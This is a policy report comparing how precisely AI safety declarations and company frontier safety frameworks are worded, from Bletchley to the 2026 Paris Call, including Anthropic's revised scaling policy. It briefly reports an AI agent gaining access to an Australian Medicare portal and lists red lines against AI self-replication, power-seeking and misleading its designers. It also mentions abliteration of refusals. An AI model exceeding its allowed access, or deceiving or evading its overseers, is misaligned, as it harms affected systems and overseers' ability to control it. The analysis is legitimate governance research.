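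The European Commission also signed the Paris statement, but it uses "transparency" differently. In the "Transparency" chapter of the EU's code of practice, companies that sign the code agree to document details such as a model's size, training data and energy use, and to give this information to the AI Office on request and to firms that build on the model. They don't have to publish the weights. The AI Act's article on "transparency obligations" mainly covers labelling. These different uses do little harm in EU law, because each rule specifies what a company must do. The Paris statement doesn't specify what transparency requires, so Modi and the Commission could both sign it and each think it supported their own policy.

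Their views do overlap a little. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, partly on the grounds that publishing a model's weights and architecture already provides a good deal of transparency. But the exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk, and the declarations are mostly about models of that kind.

Governments do not always benefit from vague terms, and "open" has become a problem for them. In 2026 the G7's digital ministers endorsed work on clearer terms and classifications for open models. According to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, they argued that ambiguity about "open" systems can weaken trust and complicate adoption. A ministry that wants to buy an open model needs to know whether it can alter the model, use it without paying or inspect the training data.

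People in the industry have argued for years about what counts as open-source AI. Meta described its Llama models as open source, but its licence banned some uses and required the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, objected. In October 2024 it published a definition for AI that requires a developer to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, and to let people use the system for any purpose. Some open-source advocates thought even this definition was too weak, because it doesn't require developers to release the data itself.

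The Paris signatories chose the more exact term "open-weight". In their text, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight models. Government.nl lists Mistral and Hugging Face, which both depend heavily on open models, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their leading models closed, signed too. They could all accept the clause, despite its clearer wording, because it is balanced and doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

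### What users, developers and policymakers want

If signatories read different policies into "transparency", we might expect people in different jobs to want different things from it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) examined this for generative AI in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* They surveyed 250 users, 94 "builders" (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. They also ran a focus group with about 20 of the users.

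Respondents chose the most important goals of transparency from a list. They then rated the importance of 13 features, such as citations, AI labels, information on training data and independent audits, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also reported whether an AI tool they used provided each feature. The gap for a feature was its average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage who said that it was available, leaving out people who didn't know. An average rating of 4.2 converts to 80, so if half of those who gave a definite answer said that their tool had the feature, the gap would be 30 points.

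Users, policymakers and builders largely agreed on what transparency is for. All three groups ranked protecting privacy among their top two goals. The other goal was safety and reliability for users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. The groups differed much more in how well existing tools served them. The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and between 17 and 20 for builders. Only 28% of users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

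System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, are the main form of public risk disclosure. While 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers knew of them or had used them, only 29% of users had. Users who knew of them found them less useful than builders did. A company can therefore keep a promise to publish its model's risks without most of its customers noticing.

People's choices also depended on what they were doing. For an everyday question to a chatbot, respondents mostly wanted explanations, sources and a sign of how confident the system was, and only 6% put independent audits among their three most useful features. When the question was about health, the share of users who wanted to know the limits on what the system should be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders, the share who picked at least one feature such as audits or training data rose from 56% to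 77% when they had to choose between models. The same person may well mean explanation by "transparency" when using a chatbot and risk disclosure when deciding which one their company should buy.

Smith and colleagues start from the premise that there is little agreement about what transparency means, but they found that the groups they surveyed did not have fundamentally different ideas of its purpose. It is easy to agree on a purpose, though, and the survey could hardly have detected the disagreements that matter for declarations. Respondents chose from a list that the researchers had written, and they didn't have to give up anything to rate a feature highly. Every group gave every feature a high average rating, from 3.97 to 4.75 out of 5. An AI company that had to publish its training data might give that feature a lower rating.

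The samples also poorly represent the people who sign declarations. The researchers recruited builders mostly through Prolific, an online panel, so few of them are likely to run frontier AI companies. They found most of the policymakers through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. The gaps are also rough estimates, because 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether their tool had independent audits, and the researchers left them out of that calculation.

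About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing that something is AI-generated, compared with 13% to 15% of users and builders. This difference bears on the wording of laws, since lawmakers in California and the EU call their labelling rules transparency rules. Smith and colleagues would rather call them disclosure rules, because they think the broader name suggests that governments have dealt with the whole problem. Mittelstadt similarly worried that company principles gave policymakers a reason not to pursue regulation.

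### Is the case for vagueness stronger than for evaluations?

The case that measures recur because they are vague is stronger for transparency, but mostly because of the general texts. The comparison near the start of this report found transparency in seven of eight documents. If we count only risk disclosure, the Paris statement of 2025 drops out and the total falls to six at most. The other texts deal mainly with catastrophic risk, and their signatories mostly seem to have had risk disclosure in mind, even when they didn't specify who should see the results. In these texts, the clauses on transparency are about as vague as those on testing. The Paris Call's promise to disclose risks is arguably clearer than its promise to support outside evaluations.

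Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted the clearer promise, to disclose "known risks," because they already published system cards and had to do little or nothing new. Outside testing could delay a release or expose a problem that the company had missed, so companies may have asked for looser wording there because they might not comply with a firm promise.

The general texts are different because their signatories may want incompatible things. Two governments that disagree about "adequate testing" usually just want different amounts of it, and they might settle somewhere in the middle. But if one government wants developers to publish the weights of their best models, and another wants the weights kept secure and test results sent to a regulator, they don't differ along a single scale. Both can sign a statement in favour of transparent AI, but any detail that satisfied one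 would probably be unacceptable to the other.

The DELTA method described earlier, which measures how much readers disagree about the cases a text covers, could test this. Suppose one developer publishes a model's weights but nothing about its risks, and another publishes a full account of the risks but keeps the weights secret. A panel of officials should easily judge these cases under the Paris Call, where the first developer has broken its promise and the second has kept it. Under the 2025 Paris statement, which asks only for "transparent" AI, the officials would probably split, and many on each side would be sure they were right.

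## Do precisely worded measures also win broad agreement?

If the same measures recur because their wording is vague, more precise wording should win less support. The texts since 2023 allow a rough check because they differ in both precision and signatories. Governments and companies respond differently to precise wording.

### Governments and the six details

The table shows how many of the six details the drafters filled in, from who must act to what follows from the result. A detail counts even if its wording is vague, but a plan to settle it later does not.

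| Text | Countries | Other signatories | Testing clause | Transparency clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | the European Union | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 | 15 organisations, including the UN and the company Hugging Face | no clause | 1 of 6 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | regional bodies | no clause | 1 of 6 |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 at launch | the European Commission | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
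| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 at first, then 9 | 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Press counts of signatories to the 2025 Paris statement range from 58 to 61. The AI Action Summit's official list has 58 states, but it includes Estonia twice. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives 61 because it includes regional blocs. Free Malaysia Today gives 86 countries for New Delhi. The September call launched with 22 names, but two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission.

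The Canadian and Dutch lists for the Paris Call also differ on companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's list has ten, and Government.nl's has nine, leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

The two texts with no testing clause have the most signatory countries, and the two with the fullest clauses have the fewest. If detail were unrelated to the number of signatories, five texts with these scores would fall into this order one time in thirty. The vagueness explanation predicts this order, but so do several others.

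### Invitations and time

The number of governments that sign a summit declaration depends mostly on how many the host invites. According to CSIS, Britain capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas France welcomed more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the Paris summit. About 93% of the countries at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, compared with at most 57% in Paris, although the Paris text was much vaguer. The true gap is probably smaller, because some countries in Paris may have sent only researchers or business people, who couldn't sign for a government.

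Governments also had different amounts of time to sign. Free Malaysia Today reports that India's government delayed publishing the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The two 2026 texts on frontier AI remain open for endorsement, so their totals may keep rising. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries behind the September call one day after its launch, and three governments joined the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories about as quickly.

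The September call and the Paris Call are the closest pair, because governments signed them seven weeks apart. Only five of the 20 countries that originally signed the September call also signed the Paris Call, even though its wording on outside testing is looser. If loose wording attracted governments, most of the 20 should have signed. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain had asked for mandatory testing, and none of them is on the Canadian or the Dutch list. The most likely reason so few signed is that President Macron brought together only about 50 people, including company executives and researchers, and most governments were not represented.

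### Companies signed the more detailed texts

Among companies, the relationship runs the other way.

| Text | Companies | Details in the testing clause |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 at the summit | 6 of 6 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | about 25 | 6 of 6 |

Google signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but not the Paris Call, so a general dislike of detailed text doesn't explain why it stayed out of the Paris Call. Meta fits the vagueness explanation a little better. It accepted the White House accord, which has the fewest details, and refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainty. But Meta also signed the Seoul commitments, which have all six details.

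The Seoul companies could agree on a complete clause because each set its own threshold, as companies also do under the EU code. This differs from vague wording because the drafters write a clear procedure and let each signatory choose the number that everyone would disagree about. Counting details therefore has a weakness, because a threshold that a company picks for itself counts the same as one it shares with its rivals.

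The EU code is easier to sign for two other reasons. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so signing adds less of a burden. And many signatories are too small for the chapter on systemic risk to apply to them, so they gave up nothing by accepting it.

### Why Britain and the United States refused a vague text

A few governments have faced most of these choices, and their records are more informative than the totals.

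| Government | Bletchley | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | signed | declined | signed | did not sign | took part, did not sign |
| United Kingdom | signed, as host | declined | signed | did not sign | signed, on the Dutch list |
| China | signed | signed | signed | did not sign | did not sign |
| France | signed | signed, as host | signed | did not sign | signed, as host |

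Only China's endorsements correlate with how precisely the texts are worded. It endorsed the three with the fewest details and did not join the two with the most. France, by contrast, did not join a call that Finland and Norway had launched but signed the one that Macron launched, although the two have many of the same measures.

Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity and avoided hard questions about national security. This appears to be direct evidence against the idea that measures recur because they are vague. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley, which would mean that Britain declined because the text was too vague.

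But Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which also had no concrete commitments. Then it stayed out of the September call, which was far clearer about global governance, since its signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. If a lack of practical clarity had been the main obstacle, Britain should have made the opposite choice both times.

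National security may have mattered more. The New Delhi signatories did mention the security of AI systems and the danger of new pathogens. Politics is another possible explanation. Before the Paris summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer's *Leaked* that if the new American administration did not sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. On the day of the refusal, according to The Standard, Downing Street said only that Britain would join initiatives it judged to be in the national interest. A government spokesperson added that it agreed with "much" of the text.

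According to CSIS, the United States objected to the statement's content, disliking its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Olson found Vice President JD Vance's complaint about excessive regulation baffling, since the statement regulated almost nothing. She guessed that the real reason was anxiety about China.

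A year later the United States signed in New Delhi, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still sign because the declaration praised "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

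Vagueness alone cannot explain why the United States signed one text and not the other, because both were vague. The Paris statement would have required the United States to do almost nothing, but it contained words that the new administration was campaigning against at home. A government can read its own policy into loose wording only if none of the words are tied to a policy it opposes.

The United States signed at Bletchley under Joe Biden and refused to sign in Paris under Donald Trump, so the change probably had more to do with the 2024 election than with any difference in wording. Britain has changed prime minister twice since Bletchley. The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc, and might not have wanted to join somebody else's proposal first.

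### What changed between the leaked draft and the final text

If negotiators remove details to win signatures, an early draft should be more exact than the final version. Readers can check this for the 2025 Paris statement because Transformer published the full draft of 30 January, and the summit ended on 11 February.

The two texts are almost identical. In the final version, "XX countries" became "over 100 countries", the paragraphs are numbered, and there are three new footnotes. It even keeps a slip in the sentence about the job market, in which governments hope to learn more "though the creation of network of Observatories". Nobody seems to have edited the text closely in those twelve days, or bargained over each clause.

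The footnotes make the statement more exact. One names the nine countries that founded a new platform for public-interest AI, and another ties a phrase about dialogue to an earlier UN summit on the information society. The third limits the whole statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". That limit is clear, but it also weakens the statement by excluding military systems.

The draft was already vague by 30 January, so this comparison would not reveal any earlier bargaining. But a simpler explanation for the missing safety measures is that the host didn't want them. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that talks on security threats and on companies' safety frameworks took place in nearby hotels because the main programme had no room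 for them.

The statement was specific where the French government did have a project. It named the International Energy Agency as the partner for an observatory on AI's energy use, and its platform had a list of founders. But the clause on transparency promised only to continue unspecified work. A drafter who doesn't care about a subject may include a vague sentence on it out of politeness, rather than to win over reluctant governments.

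### Human control over nuclear weapons

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China rarely agree on military technology, and neither has endorsed the September call or the Paris Call.

The agreement is short, but it is much clearer than a request for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI because it specifies who is bound and which decision people must make. Giving a computer the power to launch a missile by itself would plainly break it. Some cases are still borderline. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data, reports an incoming attack with 95% confidence and recommends retaliation, and the president has six minutes to respond. The president would make the decision, but the AI system's output would largely determine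 it.

Other governments had already adopted wording that dealt with this problem. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would cover the radar analysis. About 60 countries endorsed nearly the same words in September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China did not, but two months later it accepted the shorter version, which mentions only the decision.

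That sequence fits the law of the least ambitious program, since the measure became narrower when the more reluctant party joined. But it is weak evidence, because the Seoul text covered many other military uses of AI, and China may have objected to one of those. Even the shorter version was precise enough to exclude something.

The measure has spread less than one might expect. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The measure is also missing from all five texts in the first table. The footnote to the Paris statement may explain why, as it notes that the Paris summit, like earlier ones, dealt only with civil uses. A precise measure can therefore fail to recur because of how organisers divide up subjects, even when rivals support it.

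Both governments also gave up little by agreeing. American policy already kept a human in the loop, and no Chinese leader is likely to want a computer that could start a nuclear war without him. The two governments may have different fears, such as a technical error, a hacked system or a loss of political control over the armed forces, but they could still agree on the action. This makes it a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

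### The Beijing red lines

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety drew up a more detailed list in Beijing in March 2024. The participants wanted five red lines, which in shortened form are:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
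- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

These are more precise than the governments' clauses because they name things that must not happen. But "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" are vague, and scientists who signed the list could disagree about how they apply to many real systems. The rule on copying is the clearest, but even it leaves open whether an engineer gives "explicit" approval by approving hundreds of changes a day that an AI system has proposed for its own successor.

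Two months later, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, not including China, met in Seoul and issued their own statement. It listed among severe risks an AI system replicating itself "without explicit human approval", which is almost the wording the two dozen scientists had used in Beijing. The scientists wanted nobody to build such a system, while the ministers agreed to "identify thresholds" at which risks like this one would become severe. The leaked Paris draft already omitted those thresholds.

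The phrase "red lines" has won wider agreement than specific red lines have. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent people, over 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and enforceable, but leaves them to decide what the lines should be. Supporters who care most about autonomous weapons can therefore sign alongside those who care most about self-replicating systems.

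So the number of supporters grew when the list was left out. The organisers may have had more time, more staff and a better platform than the scientists in Beijing, and it makes sense for a call addressed to governments to leave them something to negotiate. Even so, the vagueness explanation predicts this increase. The Paris Call came out seven weeks before the deadline and contains no red lines.

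### A third of the research budget

At their first meeting, at Ditchley Park in October 2023, the same scientists said that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments should fund safety research in at least the same proportion. This is the only measure in any of these documents with a number that applies equally to every company.

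The spending target looks precise because it gives a number, but whether a company meets it depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on preventing loss of control and another 25% on making its products more reliable. If reliability counts as safety, the company spends 35% and meets the target. If it doesn't, the company spends 10% and falls far short. An auditor could check the company's accounts and still not know whether it had met the target.

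Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other researchers repeated the figure, calling for at least a third in an essay that same month and again in *Science* in 2024. They were largely the same people, so the repetition is little evidence of broad agreement. Governments didn't adopt the figure. The Bletchley signatories, who met within days of the Ditchley statement, agreed to support safety research without saying how much to spend. In the Paris Call, developers agree to work on internal governance with "adequate resources", but no amount is specified.

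The obvious difference is who would pay. Precise demands are easy to agree on when other people must meet them. The scientists at Ditchley would have lost nothing if companies had moved a third of their budgets to safety, and some of them worked in the field that would have received the money. An executive who signed would have had to take the money from other projects.

The October 2026 letter on containment is a similar case. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries wanted new frontier models to start out air-gapped (cut off from all outside networks) under independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted a registry of serious incidents. Air-gapping is fairly easy to check, and it would slow a company down because engineers couldn't connect a new model to the internet or to most of their usual tools. A few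 days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Four weeks after the letter, the developers in Paris promised to be able to shut their models down, but did not promise to air-gap them.

This also applies to governments to some extent. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most of the leaders who asked for mandatory testing in September were asking it of foreign firms. Canada and Germany are partial exceptions, because Cohere is Canadian and Black Forest Labs is German.

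Bengio supports the Paris Call through his organisation LawZero. He had also signed the October letter, which argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. These positions are consistent if he thinks a weak text is better than none. But we can infer very little from his support for the Paris Call about the rules he wants.

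## What do signatories do after they sign?

Signatories can agree to a vague promise without deciding exactly what it means, but they have to choose an interpretation when they act on it. The Seoul company commitments of May 2024 are the best case because the companies agreed to publish documents that anyone can compare with the promise. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

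### Who published a framework?

The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had a framework by September 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs by the month of the Seoul summit, so signing probably changed little for them.

By late 2025 there were 12 published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name six signatories that had still not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral later signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

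Most signatories therefore kept the clearest promise, which was to publish a particular document by a particular date. That promise was also easy to keep, since a company could do so without changing how it built its models.

### How specific are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the French organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion it ignored, 25% on one it partly addressed and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

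Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion across the frameworks would have scored 54%.

These scores don't measure vagueness alone, because a company also loses marks for omitting a subject or making a clear but weak promise. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it scores what companies wrote, not what they did. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The findings on individual criteria are more useful here than the totals.

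The table compares four companies and includes two versions of Anthropic's policy. The 2025 rows rely on Stelling and colleagues.

| Company and version | What counts as too dangerous | What the company does if its safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | levels of capability, each with its own required safeguards | pauses training of more capable models, and withdraws a released model as a last resort |
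| OpenAI, 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capabilities, linked to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | halts further development at the critical level, but makes no promise about withdrawing a released model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "critical capability levels", linked to "severe harm", which it does not define | no clear, binding promise to halt |
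| Meta, 2025 | a list of catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud | stops development, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | similar capability levels, mostly as recommendations for the whole industry | promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |

Companies interpret "intolerable" very differently. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid, and the attack killed 300 people and cost $20 billion, the harm would be well over xAI's limit but well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm.

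None of the 12 companies said how likely such a disaster would have to be before it counted as intolerable. A company could use OpenAI's definition to justify stopping at a one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths or at a one-in-a-million chance.

The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), states, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Yet eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for measurable capability thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". A threshold need not be a number, but outsiders must know what it means to tell whether a company has crossed it.

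The companies had also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take outside advice on them. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented its process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on that decision. Some may have consulted governments privately without saying so in their frameworks.

Companies were precise about different things. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to published security levels for preventing theft of a model, while OpenAI declined to specify what level of security would be enough. OpenAI was more exact about safeguards against misuse, where Meta aimed only to reduce the risk to "moderate levels". This is some evidence for the vagueness explanation, because companies that signed the same paragraph filled in different parts of it. But they also have different products and concerns, and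 the Seoul text explicitly left the thresholds to them.

### When companies test

The early frameworks were fairly similar on when to test models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the three policies it compared typically provided for tests during training and before and after deployment. All three also set conditions for halting development.

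By 2025 the differences were larger. Anthropic was the only company that tied its tests both to the calendar and to computing power. It would comprehensively assess its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, or after six months' worth of improvements made after training. The South Korean company Naver planned to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies said little or nothing about how often they would test. Meta promised periodic exercises to identify new threats, but did not say how often.

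Google DeepMind's testing commitments became less exact over time. In its first framework (2024), the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement. In later versions, it promises to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

Anthropic's record suggests why companies retreat from exact schedules. Its first policy, in 2023, required tests every three months. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. A three-day delay would not have broken a promise to test "regularly".

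The longer interval may well have produced better tests. But the example shows a drawback of precise promises. A company can break one through a trivial delay, and critics can prove it. Loosening the rule is then easier to justify than missing the deadline again.

xAI's revision is harder to defend. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out in August without them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders lost a standard that the model would have failed.

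### Anthropic's change of policy

In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Later versions kept a similar promise, but Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

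In the current version, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
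- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it is safe. It will then delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

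There is a large gap between these two situations. If three companies are about to build a highly capable model and one of them has poor security, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are safe. This may be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which an unconditional promise to pause would have mattered most.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. Any company is free to pause, though, so this adds little to what outsiders can expect.

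In exchange, the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its competitors impose similar risks anyway, it must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company has to have outside experts review its reports only in limited circumstances.

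In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to a combination of slow government action, higher-level safeguards that might be impossible for a single company to achieve, and thresholds that had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such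 studies ended.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with a threshold for automating research, which depended on whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The threshold had looked fairly precise, but it became vague when models got close to it. In February 2026 Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

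Drafters may not always be able to remove vagueness by adding detail. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some of its exact testing rules with more general ones, partly because new research could make particular methods outdated. Some of its later vagueness reflects how little anyone knows about measuring the dangers of AI.

### Was the old promise firm?

Readers disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions.

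In 2023 Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have to press the American government to act.

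Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep, although they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Other companies might also weaken their frameworks without adopting the new reports.

The exception was reasonably clear in the footnote, but people remembered the headline promise, and anyone who read the main text without the footnote would have formed the wrong impression. The problem was where the exception appeared, rather than vague wording.

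### Do both versions fit the Seoul wording?

Under the Seoul text, a company may continue with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 fits this fairly well. It set thresholds with required safeguards and said the company would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. The main difficulty is a footnote that allowed Anthropic to go ahead with weaker safeguards if a competitor had already done so.

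The 2026 policy is much harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise. It allows Anthropic to report that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, argue that its own models add little to that risk, and continue. Someone who remembers the Seoul promise as "we will stop if it's too dangerous" would surely say Anthropic has withdrawn it.

Anthropic could reply that its threshold now concerns the risk it adds to what competitors already impose. The Seoul text arguably allows this, since it permits companies to define thresholds by "estimates of risk" or "other relevant risk factors". Anthropic could also point out that OpenAI and Meta had clauses in 2025 that took account of what other companies' models could already do.

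If every company uses this reading, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each company may release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, because 5% is a small addition. After ten successive releases, the riskiest model could be 63% riskier than at the start, although no company had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

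In the introduction to the Seoul commitments, the signatories said that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and that they would explain the changes publicly. The promise not to proceed is in paragraph IV, so a company can revise it, publish its reasons and still claim to have kept its commitments. Anthropic published its reasons at length, though its announcement did not mention Seoul.

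Both versions therefore fit the Seoul text as a whole, but only the earlier one fits the promise that made the text look strong. The revision clause plainly permits companies to change their approach, so it isn't vague. The earlier count correctly gave the Seoul testing clause all six details, but it didn't measure how easily a signatory can get out of the promise. A detailed promise that a company can revise may constrain it less than a vaguer one that it can't.

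### How soon is "timely"?

How companies interpret a vague word matters most when something has gone wrong. One of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this before it told the Australian government. Industry guidance calls for "timely" reporting but doesn't specify how long a company may wait.

Part of the difficulty is deciding when the period starts. A company's computers may record the access on Monday, an engineer may notice it on Thursday, and a security team may confirm two weeks later that the agent got in. If the company reports it the next day, it may consider the report prompt, but the victim would count a delay of more than two weeks. Companies have a legitimate reason to check first, since false alarms waste time, but they also have a reason to delay bad news.

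Lawmakers have set exact deadlines for other reports. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, which is clearer than "timely" but still leaves room for argument about when the company knew.

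Even these deadlines might not have helped Australia, because the reports go mainly to the EU's AI Office and a Californian agency, and neither rule sets a deadline for telling a foreign government whose system an agent has entered. The Seoul commitments would not have filled this gap. Under them, companies should share sensitive information with trusted actors, including their "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters.

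### The case for starting with a vague text

Supporters of loose declarations often answer such criticism by saying that signatories can add the details later. Countries did this successfully with the ozone layer.

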